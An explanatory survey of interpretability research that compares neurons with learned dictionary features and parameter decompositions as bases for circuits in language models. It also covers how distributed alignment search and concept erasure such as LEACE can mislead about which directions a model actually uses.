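Each piece i of the weight matrix W reads the incoming vector x along one direction, qᵢ, and writes along another, pᵢ. Removing the piece changes the output from Wx to Wx − (qᵢ·x)pᵢ, which has the same form as subtracting a dictionary feature with strength qᵢ·x. But the pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights, so there is no unexplained activation.

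For every token, a second network assigns each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a number m, called a mask, between g and 1. A piece with importance 1 therefore stays unchanged, while one with importance 0 may be removed fully, partly or not at all. Training penalises both high importance and any change the masks cause in the model's output.

A piece should count as unimportant only if every permitted combination of masks preserves the output. Suppose piece A adds 3 to a score and piece B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would pass as unimportant in a test that removes all supposedly unimportant pieces together. Removing only one changes the score by 3, so under the stricter rule both are important. The rule also discourages training from splitting one mechanism into many narrow pieces, each marked as important only on its own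 kind of text. With such a split, some masks would leave the unneeded pieces switched on, and the combined output would be wrong.

Checking every combination is impossible, so the researchers used random masks and adversarial masks, which a search adjusts step by step to do as much damage as possible. They decomposed the attention and feed-forward matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 of them had nonzero importance at each token.

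| Pieces used, without the remainder Δ | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with nonzero importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss. Even a small increase in loss can correspond to a much earlier point in training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. When it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute, although figures from such different models are only roughly comparable.

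The decomposition did not meet the strict rule. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 160 steps it was 25.3. The researchers argue that complete robustness may be an unreasonable requirement, because an adversary can combine tiny amounts of interference from many unused pieces. They have not settled how much robustness is enough, so "unimportant" here means unimportant under random and moderately adversarial ablations.

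The evidence on splitting is stronger. When the number of available pieces increased eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate feed-forward blocks, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size. The method also gave a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than transcoders with their usual training, but that advantage disappeared when all the methods used the same training objective. Some pieces still seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether q·x was positive or negative.

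Removing a single learned component can have a large and specific effect. On a prompt that called for a closing angle bracket, the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one feed-forward component lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046, with the probability moving to other closing marks. In an attention block, removing one component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Ablating the heads one by one would have split this effect across several ablations.

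## Are circuits sparser in dictionary features than in neurons?

If dictionary features match a network's own components better than neurons do, a circuit should need fewer features than neurons. In 2024, Marks and colleagues found that circuits for subject-verb agreement needed far fewer features. Two years later, Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison using the neurons inside the feed-forward block instead of the coordinates of its output, and the difference nearly disappeared.

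### The original comparison

Marks and colleagues studied Pythia-70M on four kinds of sentence, each broken off before a verb.

| Sentence type | Example | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

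Every sentence had a partner in which the verb's subject switched between singular and plural. For each component, the researchers estimated the effect of swapping in its value from the partner sentence, and built a circuit from the components with the largest effects. They then tested the circuit on new sentences, setting every component outside it to its mean at that token position. The tests started at layer 2 because components in the earliest layers mostly respond to particular words, and the new sentences did not always contain the same words.

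Fewer than 100 components (features and error terms) were enough to recover most of the model's preference for the correct verb, while it took about 1,500 neurons to recover half. Eliminating the preference by ablating the circuit itself required removing a few features, compared with hundreds of neurons.

Counting an error term as one component favours the feature circuits, because an error term is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues recognised this and also tested circuits without error terms. Removing the error terms for attention and MLP outputs did limited harm, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The results from ablating the circuit itself are more convincing, because removing a few features was enough to impair performance even when every error term stayed in place.

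The choice of neurons was a bigger problem. Marks and colleagues trained their autoencoders on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and their "neurons" were coordinates of those vectors. None of these coordinates is a direct output of the MLP's nonlinear function, and the architecture does not privilege them.

A circuit with only one neuron can seem to need hundreds of components when we count coordinates of the MLP output instead of neurons. Suppose that a single neuron produces the whole effect. It adds its activation times a fixed vector to the MLP output, and in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B that vector has 4,096 entries. If the entries follow a bell curve and later layers read exactly along the vector, each coordinate contributes in proportion to the square of its entry. Keeping half of the effect then takes about 500 coordinates.

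### The same test inside the feed-forward block

Arora and colleagues used the same four sentence types with Llama 3.1 8B. For each type they had 300 sentence pairs for finding circuits and 40 new pairs for testing them. They compared seven kinds of component: the coordinates of the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, the dictionary features for each of these, and the MLP activations. The dictionaries had eight times as many features as the vectors had entries, and error terms could join a circuit as before. For each kind of component, the procedure was:

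1. Score every component on the 300 training pairs, counting the same component at two token positions as two components.
2. Take the k components with the highest scores as the circuit.
3. On the 40 test pairs, mean-ablate all the other components of that kind and measure the difference between the two verbs' logits. This gives the circuit's faithfulness.
4. Mean-ablate the circuit instead and leave the rest alone. This gives its completeness.
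5. Repeat for a range of circuit sizes and average over the four sentence types.

They first scored components with integrated gradients, as Marks and colleagues had. Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, though circuits of dictionary features were still somewhat smaller. When they used another scoring method, RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching dictionary features. The model has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 460,000 at each token position.

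The experiment ablated one kind of component at a time, so the attention heads kept running during the neuron ablations. The 200 neurons are therefore enough to restore what neurons contribute to the choice of verb, but the whole mechanism also includes attention. The 2024 circuits combined components from attention, MLPs and the residual stream, and they came from a much smaller model, so the figures of 200 and 1,500 are not directly comparable. The 100-fold difference is more informative because it comes from a single model and procedure.

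Many of the neurons also had plausible roles in the task. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-component circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the preposition after it, the important neurons were mostly in the middle layers and responded to the number of the noun. One in layer 17, for example, was active on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word, the important neurons were in the final layers and related to the form of the verb. But some high-scoring neurons had automatic descriptions with no obvious connection to grammar, such as one for the word "Times".

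### Integrated gradients and RelP

Both scoring methods build on an estimate that multiplies the change in a component's value by the gradient. That estimate can be badly wrong when the output isn't linear in the component's value. Suppose the output is v², where v is the component's value, 3 on the original sentence and 0 on its partner. Swapping in the partner's value lowers the output by 9. The gradient at v = 3 is 6, so the estimated drop is 3 × 6 = 18.

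Integrated gradients average the gradient over the path between the two values. If v′ is the partner's value,

score = (v − v′) × average gradient between v′ and v.

In the example, the average gradient is 3, which gives the correct answer, 9. In practice, researchers average over a few points, and each point requires a separate backward pass. With the ten points that Arora and colleagues used, the score in the example would be 9.9.

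RelP needs only one backward pass. The model runs as usual, but the gradient calculation treats three things as constants: the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the nonlinear factor in the activation function. In Llama's MLPs, the activation function multiplies its input x by this factor, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on x.

The main nonlinearity left is the multiplication in gated MLPs, where each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. Giving each number credit for the whole product would count the product twice, so RelP halves the gradient at each multiplication. In the example, v² is v times v, with v = 3. RelP halves the gradient from 6 to 3, and multiplying that by v gives exactly 9.

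RelP gets the right answer here because the partner's value is 0. If it were 1, the true change would be 8. Integrated gradients with enough points would give 8, but RelP would give 2 × 3 = 6. Arora and colleagues prove that RelP scores add up to the model's output when every component is measured from zero. In their main experiment they measured from the partner sentence instead, so the proof does not guarantee RelP's success there. They suggest that integrated gradients do worse partly because they are noisy in deep networks.

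### How much came from the basis?

By changing the basis and the scoring method separately, Arora and colleagues made it possible to tell their effects apart.

| Change | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs to MLP activations | Integrated gradients | Circuits about 100 times smaller |
| Integrated gradients to RelP | MLP activations | Remaining gap to dictionary features closes |
| Integrated gradients to RelP | Coordinates of MLP outputs and residual stream | More faithful circuits |
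| Integrated gradients to RelP | Dictionary features of MLP outputs | Slight improvement |
| Integrated gradients to RelP | Dictionary features of the residual stream | No improvement |

Most of the reversal therefore came from the basis. But RelP helped neurons more than it helped features, so the features' earlier advantage was partly due to integrated gradients ranking the neurons poorly.

A scoring method proposes a circuit, which researchers then test by ablating components in the unmodified model. If a circuit of 200 neurons passes, then 200 neurons are enough. If the search finds only larger circuits in another basis, a better search might still find a smaller one there. Each circuit size in these studies is therefore an upper limit on the smallest sufficient circuit in its basis, and a comparison between two bases also depends on how well the search worked in each.

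Arora and colleagues suggest that MLP activations do better than MLP outputs because the activations have a privileged basis. Their scores fit this explanation. Scores for activations had a wider spread and more extreme values, so fewer components added up to the same total effect. High scores for outputs were also concentrated in the last two layers, while those for activations were spread more evenly through the network. But activations also have 3.5 times as many coordinates as outputs and come from an earlier step of the computation. Rotating the activations at random before searching for circuits would change how the coordinates align with neurons while keeping their number and the step the same.

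The ordering was the same in several further tests. In one, the researchers scored components on single sentences instead of pairs, measuring each component's value relative to zero. MLP activations again gave the smallest circuits, whether the final test used mean or zero ablation. The researchers used zero ablation only with these single-sentence scores.

They repeated the paired experiment on two Gemma 2 models. In the 2-billion-parameter model, circuits of MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and close in size to circuits of dictionary features. Increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 to 65,000 features made little difference. The 9-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

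All of these comparisons concern subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues showed that neuron circuits can be informative for other tasks, but they did not compare the size of these circuits with that of feature circuits. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. These 23 formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. The groups matched those that Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 using learned components in a different model.

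Scaling the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Rescaling just one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions. The experiment shows that some neurons have clear roles, but it doesn't show how common such neurons are, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and set the scaling for each group separately.

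### Training the ranking

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues replaced the gradient formulas with a learned ranking. Every component starts with the same score. Each training step picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-scoring components mostly intact, and shifts the others towards their values on the partner sentence. It then adjusts the scores to strengthen the model's preference for the original answer. Because the circuit size varies during training, the final ranking can be used for circuits of every size.

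The researchers applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B with several bases: whole attention heads and MLP blocks, neurons, neurons together with heads, and dictionary features of MLP outputs. They measured faithfulness as they varied the share of components kept, replacing the rest with counterfactual values. Their main measure is the area under the resulting curve, and the table gives its average over the four agreement tasks.

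| Ranking | Whole heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.19 | 1.81 |
| Learned | 1.37 | 6.50 |

The choice of ranking mattered far more for neurons than for large components, which supports the view that some earlier results unfavorable to neurons came from a weak search. The learned ranking also scored highest in every other basis, including dictionary features, so gradient rankings had understated how well small circuits could perform in those bases too.

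A score of 6.50 is possible only if some of the circuits favour the correct verb by a far wider margin than the full model does, so it does not mean that the circuits are faithful. Because training rewards a wide margin, the method can gain by dropping components that favour the wrong verb.

The paper therefore adds a second measure, which tracks how often the ablated model still prefers the correct answer and gives more weight to small circuits. On this measure, the learned ranking did better than integrated gradients in some bases and slightly worse in others. A version trained more often on small circuits did better than integrated gradients.

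The main measure is circuit size as a share of all the components in a basis, so it cannot determine whether circuits are sparser in features or in neurons. The dictionaries have more features than the MLPs have neurons, so 0.1 per cent of the features is more components than 0.1 per cent of the neurons.

In the same paper, RelP did worse than integrated gradients with ten steps on a broader set of tasks with whole heads and MLP blocks as components, averaging 0.72 compared with 1.30. The best way to rank components seems to depend on their size, so a method that works well in one basis may put another basis at a disadvantage.

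### How many neurons does ordinary text need?

A circuit covers one narrow task, but researchers have also measured how many neurons a model needs to predict text in general. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that is active on every token.

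For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and zeroed the other 92.2 per cent. The loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, which is good evidence that weak activations matter little on average. The selection changes with every token, so the result does not mean that 320 fixed neurons per layer are enough.

A small rise in loss can mean that a model performs only as well as it did much earlier in training, as with the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. An average over ordinary text may also hide severe damage on rare inputs, as average accuracy did when researchers ablated the unit that responded to beds. Replying to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that a main purpose of interpretability is to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations.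 An average over familiar text gives little evidence of how a model behaves in those situations.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a more detailed reply, extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. The table covers the four families of dense models, which have a single feed-forward block in each layer.

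| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every model family, the share of neurons that a model needed fell as models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold. The falling share supports the claim that activity is sparse, but anyone trying to explain a prediction neuron by neuron has more neurons to account for in larger models.

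The result for Qwen3.6 also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues did not ablate any neurons in the shared expert. Counting those neurons raises the share of active neurons that their rule keeps from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them to stay within the same loss limit.

The router may also make neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more selective than they are. Each expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons get a narrow range of inputs. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is present.

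These counts are compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for subject-verb agreement. Their test measured only the choice between two verb forms, and mean ablation preserved whatever was constant across the sentences. Predicting ordinary text involves much more than number agreement, and zero ablation also removes the constant part of each neuron's activity. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore need about 100,000 neurons per token for general text but only a few hundred to choose the form of a verb.

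### Are the neurons understandable?

A small circuit is of limited use if nobody can tell what its components do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for polysemantic neurons. In a famous example, an image classifier seemed to spread information about cars into unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata, who helped find the example, now argues that no later layer reads that combination of neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the classifier's last layer were easy to interpret.

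Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing in language models to neurons expanding step by step into related meanings. One neuron, for example, first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain the string "iy". Preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Cammarata notes that the figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as one job, so the estimate is rough. inneratom-ai plans to test it.

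Tigges and colleagues defined a neuron's roles by the circuits it takes part in, tracing what activates it and how later components use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers also had AI agents describe each neuron, and used ablation to check the descriptions. A model simulated the neuron's strong activations from the description alone, and the simulated values repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label because the description has to predict activity that later layers use, but it covers only strong activations.

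Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron always writes along the same vector, so its effect can be consistent even when its inputs vary. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

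They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. So even when neurons are understandable, ablating one of them may not give a clear result, because other neurons may contribute something similar.

Neurons can be useful even without a complete circuit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Because neurons also require no extra training, they are a reasonable baseline for any learned dictionary.

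### The missing comparison

Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions when they studied what neurons compute. The sparsification test needs a similar control, because a 2.9 per cent rise in loss is hard to interpret without knowing how much the same sparsification along other axes would change the loss.

A researcher could rotate the activations at random, keep the largest 7.8 per cent of the rotated coordinates for each token, zero the others and rotate back. If the rotated coordinates were normally distributed, the kept ones would hold about 38 per cent of the activation's squared length. If the loss rose much more than it does with neurons, that would show that the sparsity is specific to the neuron axes. A similar rise would suggest that the model tolerates having small values removed along almost any axes.

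The equivalent test for dictionary features would keep only the strongest features and count how many the model needs to stay within the same loss limit. The error term makes this test harder to set up fairly. Keeping it lets the model use information that no feature represents, but dropping it could push the loss over the limit before the experimenter removes any features. Reporting the count both with and without the error term would at least put bounds on the answer.

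Arora and colleagues compared circuits in MLP activations with circuits in dictionaries trained on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, so the neurons and the features came from different places in the network. A dictionary trained on the MLP activations would allow a direct comparison if researchers searched equally thoroughly for the smallest circuit in both bases.

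## Can a direction look causal without being used?

An experimenter who ablates neurons or principal components chooses the axes before measuring any effects. Another approach, which Yao and colleagues used inside head L13 H7, is to search for the direction that has the predicted effect. Because that direction is chosen for its effect, a large effect is weaker evidence than it would be along an axis fixed in advance.

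### Searching for a rotation

The standard search method is distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small program with an intermediate variable, then looks for a subspace of the network's activity that plays the same role:

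1. Run the network on a source input and record the activation at a chosen place.
2. Run it on a base input up to the same place.
3. Rotate both activations, and copy the first k rotated coordinates from the source to the base.
4. Rotate back and let the network finish.
5. Compare the output with the program's output on the base input when its variable takes the value it has on the source.

Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the two outputs agree as often as possible. The share of swaps on which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. This kind of swap, known as patching, is a resample or counterfactual ablation of a learned subspace.

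A network with two hidden values shows why the rotation can matter. Its inputs p and q are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only when both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Let the base be p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1. If h₁ stored p, copying it from the source would change the answer to "true", but the sum only reaches 1.54. Rotating the pair by 20 degrees recovers p and q themselves. Copying the first rotated coordinate then gives 1.88, and the answer changes as predicted.

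Geiger and colleagues also trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, meaning that both pairs are equal or both are unequal. In its first layer, learned subspaces for the two equalities scored 100 per cent, compared with 60 for the best groups of neurons found by direct search and 50 for chance. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on training data, so they may overstate how well the learned subspaces do.

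Even a perfect score does not show what a subspace represents. In BERT, an early language model, the search found a subspace for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", which also scored 100 per cent. A second search inside this subspace isolated the identity of a single word with up to 98 per cent accuracy. BERT had apparently stored the identities of the two words instead of the relation between them. The same check on the equality network scored about 50 per cent, so that network seems to store the relation.

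Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights. It did no better than chance in small networks, but its scores rose when the hidden layer was far wider than the input. They conclude that the method cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. However, the results from the wide networks show that a search over enough dimensions can find a controlling subspace that training did not create.

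### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a search can also mislead in a trained network. As with any ablation under a linear readout, the effect of a swap is the readout's weight on the direction times the distance moved along it. These two factors can come from unrelated parts of the direction.

Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden values:

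h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The value h₁ is disconnected because it follows the input but has no effect on the output. The value h₂ is dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. Let u = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mix of the disconnected and dormant directions. The table shows the results for a base input of 1 and a source input of 5.

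| Part copied from the source | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction u | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Copying along u works as well as copying h₃. The difference between the inputs comes from h₁, but moving along u also changes h₂, which does affect the output. The swap therefore activates a pathway that the network never uses.

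Like the swap, ablating u wrongly makes it look like the carrier. Suppose the input is 5 and the experimenter sets the component along u to zero. This gives (2.5, −2.5, 5), so the output is 0, the same as if the experimenter had removed h₃.

In other cases, patching and ablation disagree for reasons unrelated to dormant pathways. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that, with a linear readout, patching measures the difference between a component's values on the source and base inputs, while removing the component measures only its value on the base input. If the value is 3 on the source and 0 on the base, patching changes the output but removal does not. If it is 3 on both, only removal has an effect.

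### The order of two names in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in a language model. When GPT-2 small completes a sentence ending in "John gave a drink to", attention heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal that indicates whether the repeated name was the first or second name in the sentence. The Name Mover Heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

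This block is a natural place for a misleading direction because its down-projection turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions, three-quarters of the space, are therefore disconnected, meaning that they don't affect the block's output. The researchers searched for one direction in these MLP activations and another in the residual stream just after the layer. They then swapped activity between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. In the residual stream, they counted a direction as disconnected if it didn't affect the queries of three Name Mover Heads.

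| Part swapped | Preference for correct name removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in MLP activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

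Swapping the MLP activations along a single direction removed nearly half of the model's preference, although swapping all the activations slightly strengthened it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction, which cannot influence the output by itself, eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in the same test. It was also similar to the direction that most shifts the Name Movers' attention (a cosine similarity of 0.78), and the heads known to send the signal wrote along it. The test sentences used new names and templates, so the search had not just memorised its training examples.

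The researchers also ran the search on a feed-forward block with random weights and added the resulting change to the real block's output. The direction it found had an even stronger effect, so training evidently did not create the pathway. The search needs only a block that receives the signal and whose output reaches the Name Movers.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT2-XL. Intervening along one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. They also showed that a common way of editing facts, which adds a simple matrix to the down-projection, is nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction in layers 20 to 35. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

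### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as discoveries about how a network arranges its representations. The small example partly supports them. Its hidden layer is linear, so rotating the axes leaves its behaviour unchanged, and Makelov and colleagues show that in suitable axes u carries the input while the other two axes are disconnected and dormant. The network's behaviour therefore gives no reason to treat h₃ rather than u as the true carrier.

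Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. For example, the axis of h₃, (0, 0, 1), has a connected part of (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5. But h₃ appears to fail the test only because the connected part has length 0.45, and swapping a one-dimensional subspace requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the connected part to length 1 makes the output 5, which removes the objection in this example, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen it.

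The example doesn't support the test either, because u also keeps its full effect once its connected part has length 1. A network with one output has only one connected direction, so the test gives every direction the same result. In GPT-2 small, where the connected subspace has 768 dimensions for the MLP activations and 192 for the residual stream, the test did separate the two directions.

The two groups also interpret the 4.2 per cent differently. Wu and colleagues see a direction that so rarely changes the answer as the result of a failed search, and argue that no one using interchange accuracy would have reported it as a finding. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components usually share a signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own. Both points are reasonable, and they show that whether an illusion seems to exist can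 depend on the choice of output measure.

The objection is stronger for the factual experiments. The researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it only had to make the model return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could do this but few of them would work on other facts.

Both teams agree on where GPT-2 small stores the order of the names. In Wu and colleagues' searches, single directions scored about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8, 48 per cent in that layer's attention output and 4 per cent in its MLP activations. The teams still disagree about whether the MLP direction is part of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definition of a true mechanism, and that the MLP could contain two real signals that cancel out. They consider such cancellation unlikely because every unused MLP between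 the two groups of heads would probably need its own cancelling pair. Their best evidence is the result with random weights, because training cannot have built a cancelling pair there.

### What can be read and what is used

Distributed alignment search selects directions by their effect on the output, whereas a probe (here, a simple classifier that reads a variable from activations) selects them by correlation. A probe can therefore pick a direction with little or no effect on the output, as the probes in Guo and colleagues' study did. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which involves removing the information a probe can read and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They found that models do not necessarily use that information.

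The result depends on how the experimenter removes the information. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same average activation. To erase a two-valued property such as sentiment, an experimenter must therefore remove the difference between the two class averages, which may lie along a different direction from the one a probe reads.

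In an invented example, an activation has two coordinates, a and b. The second depends on a review's length and has mean 2 and variance 1. The first is

a = 3 + b + s,

where s is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, regardless of length. A probe can recover the sentiment perfectly from a − b. But projecting out that direction leaves (a + b)/2 in both coordinates. For reviews with b = 3, this is 5 if the review is positive and 4 if it is negative, so a new probe could still detect sentiment.

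The class averages differ only in a, so removing that coordinate erases sentiment. The table compares three ways of removing it. The last column gives the average squared error if the output equals a.

| Method | Positive review (7, 3) becomes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Project out a, replace with zero | (0, 3) | 27 |
| Project out a, replace with its mean | (5, 3) | 2 |
| LEACE | (6, 3) | 1 |

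No linear classifier can recover the sentiment after any of the three ablations, yet the measured importance of "the sentiment direction" varies 27-fold between them. Projection to zero removes the sentiment s, the constant and the effect of length. Projection to the mean keeps the constant but removes s and the effect of length. LEACE removes only s. It replaces a with 3 + b, the best linear prediction of a from b.

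For a two-valued property, the general formula is

x′ = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁺(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁺δ],

where δ is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ⁺ is the inverse of the covariance matrix (or the pseudoinverse if it has none). Among all affine maps that equalise the class averages, this one changes the activations least in mean square. Ordinary projection removes the part of x that lies along δ at right angles to everything else. LEACE takes correlations into account, so it is usually an oblique projection.

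Making the class averages equal does not remove every trace of a property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score may still rank examples from the two classes better than chance. Later layers are nonlinear and could use other differences between the classes. If behaviour persists after LEACE, the model may not need the property, or it may use information about the property that LEACE left intact.

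### Matching brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested probe directions in a setting where they knew the relevant variables. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on bracket sequences such as ( [ { } ] ). To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open.

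Linear probes on the 64-dimensional residual stream predicted nesting depth with a correlation of 0.67 and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure with a correlation of 0.35. The researchers then projected out either the subspace that the distance probe used or a random subspace of equal dimension. The table gives the drop in accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart.

| Dimensions removed | Probe subspace | Random subspace |
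|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 points | 30.1 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 16 | 31.6 points | 62.5 points |
| 32 | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |

Removing the directions from which a probe could best read distance had little effect, as did removing depth directions. By contrast, in larger versions of the task, blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4. As in Dettmers and colleagues' experiment, the random control matches the number of dimensions removed but not the size of the change. Because the replacement value is zero, some of the control's damage may come from removing a constant.

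Another experiment complicates the conclusion that the model ignores these directions. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with key vectors at earlier ones. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys, attention to the correct bracket, which had been at least 0.98, fell by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89 for subspaces of 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the decodable directions.

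One possible explanation is that the probes read the output of the last block, after attention has already found the matching bracket. Removing a direction there tests only whether the final readout depends on it, while removing it from the queries and keys tests whether attention uses it to find the bracket. But the paper reports no control that removes random directions from the queries and keys, and removing any 32 of the 64 dimensions might disrupt attention. The attention result therefore doesn't yet show that attention uses distance or depth to find the bracket.

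### When any map is allowed

Distributed alignment search restricts itself to rotations, but networks may store variables in curved or otherwise nonlinear ways. It seems natural to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without any restriction the method becomes uninformative. If each layer may have any invertible map, a perfect alignment exists between a network and any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

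1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

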